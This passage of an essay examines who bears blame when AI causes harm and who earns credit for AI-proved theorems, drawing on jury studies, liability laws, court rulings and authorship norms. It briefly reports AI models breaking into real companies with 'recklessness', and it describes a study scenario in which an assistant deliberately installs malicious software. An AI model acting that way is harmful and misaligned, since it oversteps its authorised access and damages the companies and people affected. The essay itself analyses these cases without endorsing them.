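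The jurors' comments differ on whether blaming the AI also means blaming the company that deployed it. One juror gave the AI 35% of the fault for deleting the data but added that it could do so only if "the parameters from the deployer allow it to". Another gave the AI 65% and declined to "put separate blame" on the deployer, which is what critics of blaming models fear. Once the AI was excluded, a third juror assigned its share to its maker because "its creator should bear the burden".

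Surprisingly, jurors who thought that the AI systems they used every day could plan or feel were hardly more likely to blame the AI in the case. Joo found a much clearer link between seeing a mind in AI and blaming it, perhaps because Joo asked about the AI in the story itself. Someone may think their own chatbot has no feelings and still think that the AI in a story knew what it was doing.

### When nobody knows who made the mistake

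In Carro and Lagnado's story, people usually blamed the AI more than its user when the AI chose the crime. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found nearly the reverse. They ran four studies, with 302, 602, 296 and 601 people, about two-member teams that approved bank loans. An internal investigation had found the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but nothing showed which member had made it. Participants rated responsibility on a slider between the two members, and the human's score was 7 to 14 points higher, out of 100, when the other member was an AI rather than a person.

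This happened even when people imagined being on the team themselves. They had done nothing wrong in the story, and people usually avoid blame when they can, but they took more of it if their partner was a machine. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this partly to people thinking the human had more freedom to decide than the AI.

The two results conflict less than they first appear to, because in both experiments the party who seemed to have made the choice got more of the blame. Carro and Lagnado told their readers that the AI had made the decision. Nyilasy and colleagues didn't say who had, and people assumed that the human had been in charge. But the slider moved every point of blame that the AI lost to its human partner, and it gave people no way to blame the bank that had paired the two. We therefore can't tell from the extra points whether people would have blamed the employee at all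 if they could have blamed the bank.

In real cases, it is often unclear at first whether the AI or a person made the mistake. The scholar Madeleine Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for the nearest human operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. An employee who can't prove that the AI made the mistake is in a weak position, especially if the company keeps the records.

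People still seem to assign blame when an AI is involved. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports an experiment in which people in the United States, Japan and Germany held a team of a human and a robot about as responsible for a harm as a team of two humans. If they had thought that harm caused by machines fell into a responsibility gap, they should have given the mixed team scores close to zero.

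### Blame that spreads to every AI

A firm might also benefit if people blame AI in general. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, had 720 people read about an assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind, and its colleagues got into trouble. In the other, it installed ordinary software. People then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely assistants of the same kind were to do various immoral things. Reading about the sabotage raised the average rating from 2.7 to 3.9 for chatbot assistants and from 2.7 to 3.5 for human assistants.

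A second experiment, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and measured how likely people thought AIs or humans in general were to behave badly. Ezal's sabotage raised the score for AIs from 2.5 to 3.6 when Ezal was an AI, but raised the score for humans only from 4.05 to 4.15 when Ezal was human. The authors suggest that people see humanity as varied and AIs as much alike. The double standard is in how easily one example changed people's opinion of the whole group, since even after the sabotage they thought humans in general more likely to behave badly than AIs.

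The researchers measured people's expectations of AIs, not blame. Still, if expectations spread this easily, careful developers would unfairly lose trust because of a competitor's model. This could also help the careless developer, if the public remembers that "an AI" broke into a company but forgets whose it was.

### What invented cases leave out

Nearly all these participants were recruited online and had no connection to the case, and their answers had no consequences. The researchers told them what each party had done, whereas in a real dispute the company holds most of the evidence, publishes its own account, and has lawyers who help decide what a jury hears. Joo collected data before ChatGPT existed, and people who have since used chatbots at work may judge chatbots differently.

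Real verdicts can't easily show how much blame juries would give an AI because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, the AI isn't a party when juries divide fault. A study they cite found that jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals, which would work against an AI firm. But the jurors were also more suspicious of people who claimed injuries, which would work against the firm's victims.

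### What a California defendant can still argue

In 2022 Jake Moffatt booked a flight to a grandmother's funeral after Air Canada's chatbot said a discount could be claimed after the trip. The airline's policy actually required passengers to ask before flying. Moffatt took the case to a tribunal in British Columbia, where Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this argument, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and ordered it to pay $812.02 in damages and fees.

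Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI and is sued over a harm from asserting in their defense that the AI caused it autonomously (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), no defendant had yet won with this argument, but the bill's supporters didn't want to wait for decades of lawsuits.

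TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, feared that courts would read it as excluding all evidence about how an AI behaved. The Senate amended it in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remain. If a kidney patient sued over a chatbot's advice to double the dose of a painkiller, the company could still argue:

- that the advice didn't cause the injury, for example because the patient never took the extra pills;
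- that nobody could have foreseen advice of this kind;
- that someone else was at fault, such as the pharmacy that skipped its tests or the patient who ignored a warning;
- any other *affirmative defence*, a reason for not being liable even if the patient's account is true, such as that the patient sued too late.

The patient still has to prove the case. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025), Krell, who wrote the bill, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail". "Simple" fits better than "powerful", because a company that took proper care is in much the same position as before.

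AB 316's line between the barred argument and the permitted ones makes moral sense, because "the model did it by itself" isn't an excuse, while "nobody could have known that it would do this" sometimes is. But the law helps less with blame leakage, because a California jury can't blame the AI and the defendant may invite it to blame the user or the victim instead. Nguyen and colleagues put their jurors in much the same position, and many of them moved the AI's share of the blame to the user or the victim.

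### When a firm's AI speaks, who is speaking?

On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries that Google generates above its search results. The summaries had linked two local publishers to scams and subscription traps. The court found that the system had confused the publishers with other companies, So (2026) reports in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*.

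German courts had long shielded search engines from direct liability for the pages they list. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) gives the court's reasons for refusing that protection to Google's AI Overviews. The summaries were newly worded text, they contained claims that appeared in no source, and treating them as search results would leave people without a remedy against machine-generated falsehoods. The court forbade Google to repeat the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) finds the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

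Google argued that users generally know AI answers can be wrong and can check them. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court dismissed this argument. It is a weak reply to the publishers, who couldn't make every reader check the summaries. Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* (2026) reports that they wrote to Google demanding that it stop, and that Google left the false claims up. After that letter, Google could no longer plead ignorance of the error, which matters more for blame than whose words they were.

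According to the trade magazine Security Management, the court also held that the summaries don't have the free-speech protection a person's opinions would have, because an algorithm produced them. So Google is responsible for the summaries but can't defend them as its opinion. Those two conclusions are compatible, since a company can be responsible for what its machine produces even if the output doesn't express anybody's view. Google said it would appeal, and the decision wasn't final.

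### Rules for several firms at once

A 2026 Colorado law, which replaced the state's earlier AI Act, divides liability between developers and deployers when both are at fault. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers claims under the state's antidiscrimination law about important decisions that automated systems materially influenced. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, the law divides liability according to *relative fault*. Neither party can assign a share to the software, but a developer who shows that the deployer was more careless will be liable for less.

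The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. For products released from December 9, 2026, an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. If two or more businesses are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the whole sum from any one of them. This protects victims better than dividing liability by fault, because they can be paid without first working out which firm did what. Like a recall, an award under the Directive wouldn't show that the firm deserved blame.

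### Why blame needn't add up to 100%

Suppose a seventeen-year-old courier reads messages on his phone while cycling and knocks down a pedestrian. His employer sends couriers messages all day and rewards quick replies. His father noticed last week that the bicycle's brakes were failing and didn't bother to mention it. If investigators learn about the phone first, they will blame the courier. When they later learn about the messages and the brakes, they will have two more people to blame, but the courier was still just as careless to read his phone in traffic. All three can be fully at fault, because each failed to act as they should have.

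On this view, the total blame grows with the number of wrongdoers, even though the pedestrian has only one broken leg. Critics may object to this, but the blame should grow because more people did wrong.

Another person's conduct can reduce someone's blame in a different way, by giving them an excuse. If the employer had threatened to sack any courier who didn't reply at once, the courier would be less to blame because he had less choice. If his father had assured him that the brakes were fine, he couldn't be blamed for trusting them. In both cases his blame is reduced because of what he could do or what he knew, not because someone else has taken part of a fixed total.

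The same test applies to a firm and its model. A model's bad choice excuses the firm only if it shows that the firm couldn't reasonably have foreseen or prevented the harm. Someone who thinks a model can be blamed might blame it less after learning how its developer trained it, but would rarely have reason to blame the developer less after learning what the model decided.

### When sharing is zero-sum

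Money is different from blame, because a victim who loses $100,000 can recover it only once. Courts in many American states divide damages by percentages of fault, so every percentage point a jury gives one party comes off another. If a jury assigns the victim 25% of the fault instead of 10%, the defendants pay the victim $15,000 less.

The result also depends on who can pay. Suppose the loss in the manuscript case was $100,000 and the user has no money. If each defendant owes only its own share, the victim collects $55,000 from the deployer under Juror A's verdict and $30,000 under Juror C's. Under *joint and several liability*, which the EU Directive uses, the victim can claim everything the defendants owe from the one that can pay. The victim then collects $90,000 under Juror A's verdict and $75,000 under Juror C's. Nguyen and colleagues want American states to adopt this rule for deployers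 and users who were careless with generative AI.

They also checked whether jurors would distort their findings once they knew how each percentage would affect compensation, and few did. Only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed a legal threshold after jurors learned of it, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who weren't told about one. One juror had put the victim's fault at 50%, which meant no compensation under the rule in question, and made "a small adjustment" to 49% after learning this.

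Joint liability can't help when the blame shifts to the victim alone, as it did in 23 of the 97 verdicts, because it only decides which defendant pays. The law on employees offers a better approach. An employer who is liable for an employee's wrong must answer for the employee's entire share of the fault. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, the jury gave an employee 19% and the employer 45%, and the court added the two together. The combined 64% exceeded the state's 60% threshold, so the employer was liable for all the damages.

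A court could treat an AI the same way, by letting jurors give it a share of the fault and then adding that share to the deployer's. Jurors A, B and C all began by giving the AI 15% and the deployer 40%, so in each case the deployer would be liable for 55%, and the victim's share would stay at 10%. Jurors who blamed the model would therefore be adding to what the deployer owed.

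## Whether credit goes where blame goes

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page mathematics paper with Claude as its only author. It settles the invariant subspace problem, which had occupied mathematicians since the 1930s. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator, a well-behaved way of transforming a space, must keep some smaller closed part of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space within itself. (In the plane, a sideways stretch keeps every point of the horizontal axis on that axis.) Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator that doesn't. Three months earlier, Anthropic was explaining why its Claude models had broken into real companies. If a model can't be blamed for a break-in, it is unclear whether it can deserve credit for a theorem.

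### Who got the credit

According to *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, a Russian news report (Antipov, 2026), an internal research version of Claude found the proof on November 14. Anthropic hasn't said exactly which model it was. The company's mathematicians studied the model's reasoning, confirmed it and improved the write-up. Claude had borrowed the general idea of building an operator out of blocks from a paper that OpenAI published in October, but it devised a different way for the blocks to interact. The byline credits the product line, although an unreleased model found the proof, and the people who checked it are not listed as authors.

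Other results in 2026 were credited in different ways. The Riemann hypothesis says that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line, and in August Claude raised the proportion proved to lie there from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic called this "Claude's finding" and named the mathematicians whose work Claude had combined. It credited a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to a team of agents running an internal research model. When Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic researcher, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in November, the credit went to a person working with AI. ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) also put the person first and called Claude a "tool".

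The fiercest dispute over credit concerns a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. About 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents took 88 hours to prove that these equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and OpenAI published the proof on September 8. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said OpenAI had taken up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denied having seen that work. It also said that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the previous two months couldn't have influenced its model, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). Both sides treat this as a dispute between people and a firm, and the agents that found the proof hardly figure in it.

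Anthropic also names its models more precisely when it discusses harm. Its September assessment of the break-ins found faults in particular versions, such as Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7. That was sensible, since a developer has to know which model to repair. But when a theorem is credited only to "Claude", every model that Anthropic sells gets some of the credit. Even admitting a harm can advertise how capable a model is, but it embarrasses the developer in a way that a theorem does not.

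### The consistency argument

Suppose a firm says "our model proved it" about a theorem and "our test set-up failed" about a break-in. The model is the one acting in the first sentence, and in the second it is a piece of equipment that got loose. One could object as follows:

1. Either a model can act on its own account or it can't.
2. If it can, its harmful acts can be its fault, just as its theorems can be its achievements.
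3. If it can't, both the theorems and the harms belong to the people who built and used it.
4. So a firm that credits its model with theorems but never blames it for harms needs a reason for the difference.

A firm that praises a model for its successes but doesn't blame it for its failures is inconsistent, but this doesn't show which practice the firm should change. Someone who holds the product-line view can stop praising the model, and someone who thinks models are agents can start blaming it too. Critics of AI firms can make the opposite mistake by crediting the engineers for a theorem and blaming a rogue model for a break-in.

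In July Anthropic acted much like the firm in the example, when it judged the break-ins to be mainly a failure of the test set-up. In August it wrote that treating a whole mathematical space at once took "courage", and that this was in some sense the step that let Claude reach its result. In September it found recklessness in its models. Courage and recklessness are both character traits, so by then Anthropic was praising and criticising its models in similar terms, and both judgments fit attributability.

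### Reasons to treat credit differently

One reason a firm might give for treating credit and blame differently is that crediting a model with a theorem seems to harm nobody. After a break-in, however, somebody has to explain what happened, repair the damage and pay for it. A model can do little of this, so blaming it may leave the victim with nothing.

But misplaced credit can wrong people. If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI's announcement deprived two mathematicians of recognition for their method. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June 2026, warns that models often fail to cite the human work they draw on. Mistakes about credit are less serious when nobody loses out, but that doesn't explain how a model could be an agent when it proves a theorem and a tool when it breaks into a company.

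Another reason is that praise can simply mean admiring a thing's quality. People praise a car for its handling without thinking that the car deserves credit. In this sense, a firm can call its model brilliant at mathematics and still hold the product-line view. But it should then be as willing to say that the model has a dangerous defect, and not only that the test set-up failed. Admiration also doesn't justify listing a model as an author of a paper, since astronomers admire their telescopes without listing them as authors.

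A better reason is that credit and blame can depend on different abilities. A four-year-old who composes a good minuet deserves credit because she has musical ability, but she can't be blamed for smashing her brother's violin because she does not yet have moral competence. A model might be good enough at mathematics to deserve credit for a proof and still lack moral competence. A firm can consistently hold this view, so the second step of the argument fails as it stands.

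This defence would, however, require the firm to say that its model lacks moral competence while selling it as honest and considerate. It also doesn't extend to moral praise, because anyone who gives moral credit to the Anthropic research model that called off its attack assumes that it has the competence that blame requires. They then have to explain why a model that carried on with its attack isn't at fault.

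The philosopher Susan Wolf's "Asymmetrical Freedom" (1980) argues that people who can't help doing the right thing for the right reasons still deserve moral praise, but people who can't help doing wrong don't deserve blame. If a model's training leaves it no alternative, its good acts might count in its favour without its bad acts counting against it. But it isn't clear that the models had no alternative, since Opus 4.7 could hold back, though perhaps only when firmly told to.

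### Who may sign a paper

Academic authors take credit and responsibility together. According to the Leiden Declaration, mathematical results belong to specific authors who take credit for them and vouch for their correctness. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has four criteria for authorship. In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) write that language models arguably meet two of them, by contributing to the research and drafting the text. But a model can't approve the final version in the intended sense or be accountable for the work. *Nature* and *Science* had already barred AI authors for this reason, although several articles elsewhere had listed ChatGPT as an author.

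Preprint servers, which post papers before peer review, have similar rules. BioRxiv, medRxiv and SSRN don't allow AI tools as authors. ArXiv is the main server for mathematics and physics. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, wrote in May 2026 that authors are responsible for any errors or plagiarism that AI tools introduce, 404 Media reported. Authors who post unchecked AI output risk a year's suspension, but only if there is "incontrovertible evidence", such as citations of papers that don't exist (CERN Courier, 2026).

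Anthropic posted Claude's paper on Hexagon, a repository without peer review. Each Hexagon listing names the contributor and separately labels whether the text is mainly human-written and how much of it a human understands. A reader can therefore see who submitted a paper without assuming that person wrote or understood it.

Mathematicians haven't agreed on how to credit AI. Torres (2026), in *No. 031*, reports that Max Lieblich of the University of Washington wants to treat AI contributions like human ones, with coauthorship for substantive help and an acknowledgment for lesser help. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, regards AI as a tool and would credit only the indispensable human contributions, such as choosing the problem and taking responsibility for the result. Under Lieblich's proposal, someone would still have to take responsibility for an AI coauthor's work, because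 the AI can't.

The usual argument for having an accountable author is weaker for Claude's paper, because readers don't have to take anybody's word for the proof. Anthropic also wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), by Go Check Yourself, describes how the project rebuilt the proof and ran it through three separate checkers, all of which accepted it. But authors also answer readers' questions about why a construction works or where an idea came from, and outsiders can't question an unreleased model. Within days the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step explanation for human readers.

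In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a group whose survey of mathematicians drew over 600 replies asked AI companies to take on some of this work. The group wants companies to cite whoever first introduced an idea, even if the model found it independently, and to pay for efforts to understand results that no human yet understands. It also wants them to name the model, publish the prompts, and report how many problems of similar difficulty the models failed to solve, because a model that solves one problem in five deserves more admiration than one that solves one in five thousand. Anthropic didn't name the exact model behind Claude's paper. Huiberts makes a related criticism in *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, arguing that a disclosure note telling readers which model proved which lemma gives credit but doesn't describe the method.

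### Credit and blame for the person using the model

Porsdam Mann and colleagues are mainly concerned with people who use language models. They argue that someone can be to blame for a bad result merely through carelessness, but that deserving credit for a good one takes effort, talent or sacrifice. They call this a *credit-blame asymmetry*. A student who asks ChatGPT for an essay and hands it in unread earns little credit if the essay is good, but is fully to blame if it libels somebody.

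Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested how ordinary people judge such cases. Their final sample had 1,802 people: 448 in Britain, 463 in the United States, 603 in China and 288 in Singapore. Each person read about Robin, who produces a blog post, skims it and publishes it. Robin either writes the post by hand, uses a standard model such as ChatGPT, or uses a *personalised* model further trained on Robin's past writing. The post turns out to be either very useful or full of harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 ("none at all") to 100 ("all of it").

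| Difference in Robin's rating, in points | Britain | United States | China | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit: standard model compared with writing by hand | −18.5 | −24.7 | −11.8 | no data |
| Credit: personalised model compared with standard model | +14.3 | +17.6 | +5.1* | +17.6 |
| Blame: standard model compared with writing by hand | +11.4 | +5.5* | −3.1* | no data |
| Blame: personalised model compared with standard model | +1.8* | −2.7* | +5.3 | +3.7* |

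\* Not statistically significant.

In all three countries with data, participants gave Robin less credit for using a standard model than for writing by hand. (A programming error made the handwriting condition in Singapore unusable.) In Britain and the United States, using a personalised model restored most of that credit, and Robin's score was no longer significantly below the score for writing by hand. Blame changed much less, except that British participants blamed Robin more for using either kind of model. Chinese participants blamed Robin more for using the personalised model, but this increase was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for differences such as experience with language models.

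These results support the idea that using AI reduces a person's credit more than their blame. They are weaker evidence that blame doesn't change at all, because a study of this size could miss small differences. In every country, Robin received more blame for the bad post than credit for the good one, but the researchers caution against comparing the ratings directly because they are on different scales.

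Participants rated only Robin, not the model or the company that made it, so it is unclear whether the credit Robin lost went to the model, its maker, the people whose writing trained it, or nobody. One American participant wrote that the model "did all of the work", but people can say that of a machine without giving it credit. The experiments by Joo and by Carro and Lagnado did ask people to judge an AI, but only for harms. To test whether the public assigns credit and blame consistently, researchers could describe the same model proving a theorem in one story and breaking into a company in another, then ask for separate ratings of the model, the firm and the user.

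### The achievement gap

In 2021 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm discussed the possibility that automation would leave people with an *achievement gap*, the counterpart of a responsibility gap. Porsdam Mann and coauthors, who include both philosophers, describe it as a situation in which machines help produce good results but workers can't claim credit for many of them.

The size of the gap depends on what earns credit. The participants in the experiment seem to have rewarded effort and originality, since they gave Robin more credit for writing the post by hand, even though it was equally useful. Guo would give no credit for anything that standard AI tools could have done, even if a person did it by hand. On this standard, a mathematician who spends a year on a lemma that a chatbot could prove in an hour gets no credit for it. People could also claim little credit in the case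 of the invariant subspace problem, since the problem had been famous for decades. But some AI proofs take more human work. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, describes a person who chooses the problem, guides a system through hundreds or thousands of prompts and selects the final argument, which is much more than Robin did.

An achievement gap doesn't leave an injured person with nobody to hold responsible, as a responsibility gap can, but it can still be unfair to the people who use the models. A mathematician who posts a model's proof on arXiv is responsible for any mistakes in it but may get little credit if it is right. Earp and colleagues note that this could discourage people from using AI or from admitting that they did. The blogger profbachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, suggests that faster progress may be worth the loss of individual credit, since mathematics belongs to humanity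 as a whole. That is a fair point about theorems, but universities also use credit to decide whom to hire, so they would need another way to judge candidates.

The gap narrows if the credit goes to the firm, because building a system that can settle a problem from the 1930s takes great skill. The firm is then praised for making the prover, as a lens maker might be praised for a telescope that someone else uses to discover a moon. A firm that takes credit for the model's mathematical talent because it trained the model has a harder time disowning faults such as the model's recklessness.
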